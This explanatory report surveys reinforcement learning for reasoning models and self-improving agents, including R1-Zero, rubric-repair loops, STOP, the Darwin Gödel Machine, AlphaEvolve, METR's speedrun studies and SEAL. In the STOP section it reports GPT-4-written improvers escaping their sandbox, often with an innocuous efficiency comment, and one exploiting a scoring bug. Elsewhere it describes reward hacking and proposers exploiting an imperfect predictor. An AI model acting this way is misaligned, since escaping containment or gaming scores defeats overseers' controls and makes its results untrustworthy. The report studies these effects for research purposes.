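R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Both results are well above the human contestants' average. On the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

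DeepSeek's reward did not depend on how the model reasoned, but during training the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. Around step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and the model's scores and answer lengths both jumped.

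R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained weights, alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, barely higher than R1-Zero. It improved mostly at following instructions and pleasing users.

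The reinforcement learning cost little compared with pretraining. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, gives the cost of V3 itself, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the rest, at $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
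| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |

The last three rows add up to $294,000. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, this was the first estimate of R1's cost that DeepSeek had released. The figure excludes salaries and the trial runs on a smaller 30-billion-parameter model that persuaded DeepSeek to try the method at full size. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* had earlier estimated the cost at about $1 million. It assumed 65,536 attempts per step, but DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used 512.

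### Loops that write their own tasks

R1-Zero learned from a fixed collection of questions and went through it 1.6 times. A model that keeps improving will eventually solve nearly all of any fixed collection, and then the advantages are zero. In a *proposer–solver loop*, a model also writes the questions. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, start with a pretrained model and no training questions. In Absolute Zero, the model writes small programming puzzles, and running the code gives the right answer. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct, which works only while the majority is usually right.

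As in AlphaZero's self-play, the tasks can get harder as the solver improves, but only if something steers the proposer toward tasks that the solver sometimes gets right. The proposer also needs a way to get the correct answer to each new question, and a program can't compute one for open-ended work such as a clinical report.

Dai and colleagues found that a useless answer could exploit nearly all model-written scoring rubrics. In October 2026 they built a loop, Recursive Reward Improvement (RRI), that attacks its rubrics before training on them. A proposer reads medical references and writes a task and a rubric. An adversary then tries to exploit the rubric with a useless answer. If it succeeds, the proposer gets up to two chances to repair the task and rubric. The system adopts a repair only if a new attack is less successful against it.

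In one task, the solver must weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding for an 82-year-old who has an irregular heartbeat and has had several falls. The original rubric gave full credit to answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke-risk score or recommended a reduced dose without justification. After the first repair added criteria for these errors, the solver's average reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48, which again left room for improvement through training.

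Another model reads the successful attacks and rewrites the proposer's instructions to call for tasks on which the solver scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The solver trains with GRPO, making eight attempts at each task.

Dai and colleagues tested RRI on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The baseline method used model-written tasks and rubrics for training without attacking or improving them. A 9-billion-parameter solver scored 10.9 points higher with RRI than with the baseline, and a 27-billion-parameter solver scored 12.4 points higher. The larger solver gained 14.2 points over its untrained score with RRI and 1.8 with the baseline. With RRI, it also improved by 6.6 points on a set of finance and legal tasks it had not trained on.

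Most of the improvement came from better tasks and rubrics rather than from the attacks. For the smaller solver, improving the tasks and rubrics without an adversary raised the score from 42.4 to 50.6, and adding the adversary raised it to 53.3. Scores on writing tasks such as discharge summaries rose by 39 points, while scores on medical consultation and research each rose by half a point. After the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

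In the main experiments, a stronger GPT model judged the answers, so the result was partly a transfer from a better model. But when a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model filled every role except solver, the solver still beat the baseline by 10.3 points. This is good evidence that a model can supply a useful reward for its own training on open-ended work. However, the improved solver never became the next proposer, adversary or judge, so only the instructions improved along with it. Checking also takes many more steps than in math, where an answer needs a single comparison. Scoring one open-ended answer takes about 11 calls to a language model, because a typical rubric starts with three or four criteria and the judge votes three times on each.

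### New abilities or better aim

R1-Zero's jump on AIME could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it now reliably does what the base model could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and training raises A to 90 percent but lowers B to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

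*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest solvable grade-school problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. As training went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at what they can already do, while distillation from a stronger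 teacher can add new abilities.

DeepSeek reports that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning may therefore have brought out styles of reasoning already present in that text.

Two studies from October 2026 examined where the gains come from. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length. Under tight limits on answer length, 82 percent of the change came from finishing within the limit. On problems where training had helped most at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68 percent and the starting models 44 percent, but with a limit of 64,000 tokens the starting models scored 80 percent. With enough room to finish, the trained models' main advantage was reliability.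 Problems that only they could solve added at most 2.1 points to any score, and of 144 physics problems in this group, only 3.5 percent held up on closer checking. Yang drew only eight samples per problem, which should make it easier for a trained model to appear to solve something new, so the small number is good evidence that training rarely made new problems solvable.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 4 billion parameters write answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. So the base model could already carry out most of the reasoning. But most of the extra benefit disappeared when the researchers used the base model's own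 most likely token at the same points, so training had taught the model some decisions that the base model would not have made. The base model with the trained model's tokens also solved more AIME problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did (67.5 against 61.4 percent), so training seems to remove some useful variety.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that once a model's strategies have specialized in different problems, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The proof assumes that training only reweights strategies the model already has, so it can't show whether training creates new ones.

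### Evidence for new abilities

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on puzzles in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters. They knew everything the model had seen, so they could tell whether a strategy was new. They then trained it with GRPO on problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for its 256-token limit, so it had to find shortcuts to solve them. For example, if one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, a valid shortcut turns *bae* straight into *a*.

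The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts, mostly with valid shortcuts that nobody had shown it. The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 iterations and overtook the ordinary rules at around 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have shown only sharpening. The same result appeared on a smaller scale when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify logic circuits.

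Fine-tuning on successful attempts, as in STaR, improved the model faster than GRPO at first but then stalled. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats a bad step in a solution that happens to succeed. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole solution, including the bad step. GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts, so a bad step that is more common in failures than in successes becomes rarer.

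Results on combining skills are mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model must reach a target by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. It found that training carried over to games with more numbers and to unfamiliar forms of solution. But *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual mathematical skills but little gain on problems that combined them, and accuracy was near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

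The November 2026 results are also mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to write formal specifications for programs outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts measured. It solved 96.3 percent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7 percent for the starting model. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed as attempts increased, but the starting model still solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did in eight.

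Both sides may be describing the same process on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for a pass@k test to detect. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model completes the task 36 percent of the time. This looks like a new ability, although training has only made each step more reliable. That would fit the findings of sharpening on competition problems, which base models can often solve within a few hundred attempts, and of new abilities on tasks that base models almost never complete.

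A self-training loop that only sharpened a model would stop improving it once it reliably solved every problem within the base model's reach. Going further would take a stronger teacher or a better pretrained model, and pretraining is the expensive kind of round. Cai and colleagues show that a little help from a teacher may be enough. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by half a point. But the new material came from the teacher, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' point about distillation as much as it answers them.

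### The bill for rollouts

Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model from the first section makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems in every step, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Generation and training together take 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so one step comes to:

1,000 × 64 × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10⁸ tokens

6.4 × 10⁸ tokens × 10¹⁰ parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One step of 64,000 attempts takes about 36 GPU-hours and costs $71, nearly nine times as much as fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens. A run of 1,000 steps takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP and costs $71,000, close to the 6 × 10²² FLOP and $83,000 for pretraining the model. R1-Zero's steps were much smaller, with 512 attempts each.

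A thousand chips could do the arithmetic for one training step in 128 seconds. But a model writes its tokens one after another, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek served R1 at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a 10,000-token attempt takes 200 seconds however many chips are available, and the step can't finish until the longest attempts do, which may take several times longer than the average.

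In the cases with published figures, reinforcement learning has grown as a share of training, from 1.6 percent of pretraining compute for InstructGPT to 3.6 percent of V3's GPU-hours for R1-Zero. A tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would bring its cost to about a third of pretraining, so pretraining would still make up most of the total. A second tenfold increase would bring it to more than three times pretraining.

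METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this length doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months before. It attributes much of the speedup to reinforcement learning growing from a small base, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending. The argument is plausible as far as compute goes, but it assumes that no other source of faster progress takes over, and the post acknowledges that AI help with research could do so.

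### At most one bit per attempt

A pass or fail has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of feedback when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.1, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, regardless of the attempt's length. In the example above, 1,000 steps produce 640 billion tokens of reasoning and at most 64 million bits of feedback, or 8 megabytes. In pretraining, every token provides feedback. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, seeing that token provides 3 bits, about 30,000 times the maximum per token in the reinforcement learning run.

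The comparison somewhat undervalues reinforcement learning, because most of the information in ordinary text is about wording and incidental facts, while a verdict of right or wrong is about exactly what the developer wants. R1-Zero received at most two-thirds of a megabyte of such verdicts, and training on them raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. So little feedback could hardly have taught the model much mathematics from nothing, but it might well be enough to select among ways of reasoning the model already had. This is another reason to take the sharpening view seriously.

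As *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes, GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a good step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, but longer attempts contain more steps to credit or blame. Scoring individual steps would provide more information, but it usually requires a judge that the policy can learn to exploit.

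### When one attempt takes a day

R1-Zero's training took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 69 seconds per step. DeepSeek saved time by generating 8,192 attempts at once and splitting them over 16 steps, so the model produced a new batch only 650 times, about every 18 minutes. If every attempt took a day, the same 650 batches would take 650 days. More chips would allow more attempts in each batch but would not shorten a day-long attempt.

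DeepSeek had already run into this problem with tasks much shorter than a day. It used little reinforcement learning for software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. As one remedy, it proposed letting training continue while slow tests finish. The model then learns from attempts made by older versions of itself, which is tolerable when the delay is short but less so when the model has changed a lot in the meantime. Developers can also split long tasks into shorter ones if they can check each part.

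Learning AI research this way is especially slow and expensive. Testing one proposed training method for the 10-billion-parameter model at full size takes 42 hours and costs $83,000, while one of the math attempts above costs about a tenth of a cent. Running R1-Zero's 650 batches one after another would take more than three years with these tests, and a single batch of 8,192 tests would cost $680 million.

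## Agents that rewrite code and speed up training, 2023 to 2026

An agent can improve itself by editing its harness, the program around the model, instead of retraining the model. Each round of improvement then requires only *inference*, the computing used to run a finished model. The model runs once to propose an edit and many more times to test the edited agent. An improved harness also helps with every later task. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe editing the harness as the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself.

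### STOP, a program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also code, so it can work on itself. It only needs a score of its own:

û(I) = average over practice tasks of u(I(u, s))

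Here s is the starting solution to a task, u is the function that scores solutions, and I(u, s) is the solution that improver I produces. An improver's own score, û, measures how good its solutions are. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise û, and the result becomes the next improver.

Scoring an improver takes many model calls because the improver has to run on every practice task. If it makes 30 calls per task and there are five tasks, one score takes 150 calls, and comparing 20 candidates takes 3,000.

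The practice task was to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain bits add up to an odd number, but some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the improved improvers on five unfamiliar tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21 to 75 percent, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1. GPT-4 had mostly added well-known search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and developing each further.

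With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse. Only 12 percent of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3 percent. STaR also needed a sufficiently capable starting model and could not start with GPT-2.

GPT-4 wrote an improver that bypassed the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the code, in 0.42 percent of 10,000 attempts. These improvers usually included a comment about efficiency. One improver exploited a bug in the scoring function and got an "accuracy" of over 1,000 percent.

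GPT-4 itself did not change in any of these experiments. Zelikman and colleagues say plainly that STOP is therefore not full recursive self-improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad edit could spoil every later round. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of agents instead. Their system replaces the proofs required by Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine with benchmark tests. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and repeats these steps:

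1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. A model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
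5. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Step 5 mattered because two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also tried versions with one part of the method removed:

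| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, subset | Cost of SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% | $22,000 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | $10,000 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | $10,000 |

On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

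The third row is the most relevant to recursion. When the unimproved starting agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, compared with 30 under the full method, in which improved agents edited themselves. The 11-point difference suggests that better coding agents also make better edits. But the full method cost more than twice as much, so some of the difference may come from the extra spending.

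The successful edits were mostly sensible engineering. Some let agents view part of a file or replace a single piece of text. Others had agents make several attempts at a task and a model pick the best one, which improves the score partly by using more inference.

The prompt in step 2 includes the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, which could have let agents memorize answers. Zhang and colleagues read the edits and found no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had never used Polyglot during development.

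Gains carried over unevenly to other models. The SWE-bench agent, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 percent. The Polyglot agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini on the test tasks during development, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Some harness improvements probably make up for weaknesses specific to one model.

The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000 for 80 new agents, or $275 per agent. With two rounds running at a time, each round took about eight hours. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and about half of the agents worked well enough to take that test, so testing accounted for roughly $14,000 of the total.

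The underlying model's weights stayed the same throughout the run, as did the rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which agents to keep. Zhang and colleagues say their agents could in principle rewrite a model's training code too, but the researchers left this for later because training takes so much computing.

Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits.

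### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Agents can also rewrite the code that trains models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that improves programs chosen by engineers. The agent keeps a database of earlier programs and their scores, and includes some of them in prompts to two Gemini models. A fast model generates many ideas, and a stronger one generates better ideas. Automatic tests score the new programs, and the agent uses the promising ones in its next prompts.

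One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a *kernel*, a short routine that performs a single heavy operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

The saving on the whole run is much smaller than the kernel's speedup because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19 percent less time. For that to save 1 percent of the whole run, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of it, so even eliminating that time would have shortened training by only about 5 percent.

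On a hypothetical $100 million training run, a 1 percent saving is worth $1 million. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5 percent. It shortened kernel work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was regularly using it to design the next generation of its TPU chips (Google DeepMind, 2026). It had also taken two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

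Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so this is a real but weak feedback loop from a model to its successor. A 1 percent saving makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train or pays for slightly more training, but neither would make it noticeably better at finding faster kernels.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Karpathy's autoresearch agent made changes to nanochat, his code for training a small chatbot, that sped up training by 11 percent. A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, has a longer public record. Contestants try to minimize the time it takes to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy at predicting text, using eight H100 GPUs.

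In an April study, METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The official history credits AI agents with four of the records, each shared with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in originality, though many recent human records were no more original. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. METR could not determine how much compute the agents had used, how closely people had guided them, or how many attempts had failed.

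In a study published in July, METR (2026) ran its own agents to measure those costs directly. The study introduced the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Human researchers achieve more than the agent for the same money only when the budget is larger than that.

METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate is based on interviews with two leading contributors and a model's guesses based on the code. It leaves out a lot of background work, including about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking about and discussing ideas.

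Six models started from a record of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found none when it repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4 percent speedup.

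METR's explanation for why agents do well on small budgets and then fall behind is that they can find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run therefore adds less than the first, because it mostly looks for what the first already found. METR's set-up was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks fixing this would reduce the cost without raising the final speedup much.

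The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reach the GPUs, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes only helped a run narrowly meet the exact accuracy target.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120 if people need $1,000 per 1 percent, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The ranking of models is less sensitive to this estimate, and it shows rapid progress from older models that achieved nothing.

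### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

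The 52-fold speedup and METR's 1.5 percent came from very different starting points. Mythos Preview started with code that still had obvious faults, since one person can make it four times faster in a day. The NanoGPT code had already been through two years of competition. Its early records mostly applied known techniques, and METR estimates that each 1 percent gained in that period cost only about $200 of human work. Mythos Preview probably made many improvements of that kind very quickly. Its result is good evidence that agents can outperform people at cleaning up slow training code, but weaker evidence about code that experts have already optimized, which is what frontier companies use to train their models.

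### Why agents improve fastest at this work

A speedrun entry takes less than two minutes to test. At $2 per GPU-hour, training on eight GPUs for 85.56 seconds costs about 38 cents. The hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 42 hours and $83,000 to train, so an agent could test more than 200,000 ideas on NanoGPT for the price of testing one on that model. Speedrun entries can also be scored more exactly than most research, because a clock measures the time and a program checks the accuracy.

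The measurements are still noisy, because the same code runs slightly faster on some attempts than on others. An agent that tries enough useless edits will eventually find some that look good. Chen and colleagues, in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how often this happens when no edit helps and each gets one noisy score. The expected number of new best scores from N edits is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

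At this rate, about six of 700 edits would pass by luck. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of about 700, and those changes also sped up a larger model, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Repeating the measurements removes most of the problem. Forty repeats of a speedrun entry cost about $15, while forty repeats of the hypothetical model's training run would cost $3.3 million.

### Hardware limits and larger models

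Every chip has a maximum speed. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of it, no rewrite that does the same arithmetic can make the kernel more than twice as fast. If a whole training run were at 50 percent, perfect code would cut the cost of the $83,000 run to $41,500, and later rounds of rewriting could not lower it further. An agent could reach that limit in a week, and its rapid gains until then could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

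Methods that need less arithmetic can cut training time more than faster code can. METR cites an estimate that faster code and better methods have together cut the time needed to train a model of GPT-2's quality about 700-fold since 2019, on the same hardware. But better methods are harder to find than faster code, and agents may not improve equally at both. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems could advance quickly at particular kinds of optimization while slower progress at other kinds limits recursive self-improvement.

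Gains on small models do not always carry over to large ones. The Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting weights that people invented for the speedrun, later helped train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But many smaller tricks depend on the details of a tiny model, and the speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' settings would be "less useful for helping out on other models". A two-minute test can also miss methods whose benefits grow with scale, which produced some of the largest historical gains.

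In a more open-ended project, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as supervisor. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models.

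### Testing whether recursion caused the gain

In their October 2026 audit of 90 studies, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers usually show that they produced a better system, but seldom that the improvement process itself got better. Ninety percent of the studies tested the final system on something beyond its development tasks, but only 60 percent used tasks that had played no part in choosing the system. Few repeated the whole loop or fairly compared earlier and later improvement procedures.

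The audit matches each claim to the evidence it needs:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | New tasks, an independent grader and equal budgets for the old and new systems |
| Gains build up over rounds | A score on the same outside tasks after every round |
| The loop works reliably | At least two complete reruns, with the differences between them |
| The system has become better at improving | A swap test |
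| Those gains are growing | Repeated swap tests over time, with the total cost |

In a *swap test*, researchers give an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the resulting systems. The audit also recommends comparing the loop with ordinary search on the same budget, and running the loop with scrambled feedback to measure how much apparent progress comes from luck.

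Rising scores cannot replace a swap test, because the system and the procedure that improves it change together. Suppose two systems both score zero, but one has faults that are easier to fix, so any procedure would raise its score by 80 points and the other's by 10. If the earlier procedure works on the harder system and the later one on the easier system, the later one looks 70 points better even if the procedures are identical. A procedure can also improve while its gains shrink, because the system is already close to a perfect score.

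The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is useful but inconclusive, because the two runs edited different agents and spent different amounts. STOP's test on five new tasks came closer to a swap test, since the old and new improvers started from the same solutions, but they worked on solutions to puzzles rather than on an AI system.

The audit covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, so it may miss relevant work under other names, and it cannot cover what companies keep private. An AI assistant did the first round of classification and made many mistakes. When a person independently classified a sample, a third reader sided with the person over the assistant in 174 of 177 disagreements. The evidence looks even weaker in the corrected sample, where 45 percent of studies used properly separate tasks and 14 percent checked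 repeated runs.

In a swap test for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first and last agents would get the same code to improve and the same budget. At $10,000 per run, three runs with each agent would cost $60,000, nearly three times the cost of the original experiment. For a loop that retrains a model in every round, each run would also include the cost of training.

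## Models that run training themselves, 2024 to 2026

An agent that rewrites a harness or a kernel can test a change within minutes, but one that decides how to train a model has to wait for the training to finish. If its reward is the quality of the trained model, each reward requires a training run, as in the first architecture searches, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of rewards.

### SEAL: fine-tuning a model to score its own data

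*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a language model learns to write its own fine-tuning data. The model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, training text based on the passage, sometimes with training settings. The system fine-tunes the model on that text, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing the passage again. The result determines the reward for the self-edit. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, and the model's own text worked better than text from GPT-4.1.

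Training can't optimize this reward directly, because the reward depends on the weights after fine-tuning and gives no gradient for the weights that produced the self-edit. SEAL therefore works much like ReST-EM. It tries many self-edits, keeps those that helped, and fine-tunes the model to write more like them. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), tried 15 self-edits for each of 50 passages in every round, fine-tuning a copy of the model for each of the 750 self-edits. Each job was small because it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If each job took one minute on one GPU, a round would take 12.5 GPU-hours. If each job were instead a ten-hour pretraining run on one GPU, a round would take 7,500 GPU-hours.

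SEAL is recursive in that the updated model writes the next round's self-edits. The recursion is limited because people supplied the passages and the questions, so the model learned to absorb a given text but didn't learn to decide what was worth learning.

### LM2LM: predicting the result of a training run

Changes to pretraining cost far more to test. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of using reinforcement learning to teach a model to propose better pretraining recipes. Their example has 100 updates, each with 32 research situations and eight proposals per situation, for a total of 25,600 proposals. Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, so testing every proposal this way would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. Even at ten GPU-hours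 per test, the total would be 256,000 GPU-hours.

Their method, LM2LM, replaces nearly all of these tests with predictions:

1. **Propose.** The model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a small language model and its training recipe, along with the results of up to eight earlier experiments. It writes eight proposals for changing the recipe.
2. **Predict.** A second model, GPT-6-sol, reads each proposal together with the records of real experiments, 100 at the start. It predicts how much the change would improve the small model's ability to predict text. Its own weights never change.
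3. **Reward.** The system scales the predicted gain to the size of gains usual for that small model and caps it. A variant of GRPO then makes the better proposals in each group more likely.
4. **Refresh.** Three times during training, the researchers run between 31 and 38 of the proposals that the predictor rates highest and add the real results to its records.

Over 96 training steps, the predictor scored about 24,600 proposals, while the researchers ran only 200 real experiments, which took about 2,800 GPU-hours.

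The refreshes were essential, for the reason Gao and colleagues gave for reward models in general. Training moves the proposer toward proposals that the predictor scores too highly. A predictor with fixed records ranked 72 percent of pairs of proposals correctly early in training, but only 37 percent by step 128, which is worse than chance. With refreshes, the figure stayed between 61 and 69 percent.

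For example, the original predictor predicted that one change to the training of NanoChat models would help, but the change did harm. Without refreshes, the share of NanoChat proposals that included it grew from about 30 percent to 79 percent. With refreshes, the first batch of real experiments included the change seven times, and five of those runs came out worse than the standard recipe. The change's share of proposals eventually fell to 8 percent.

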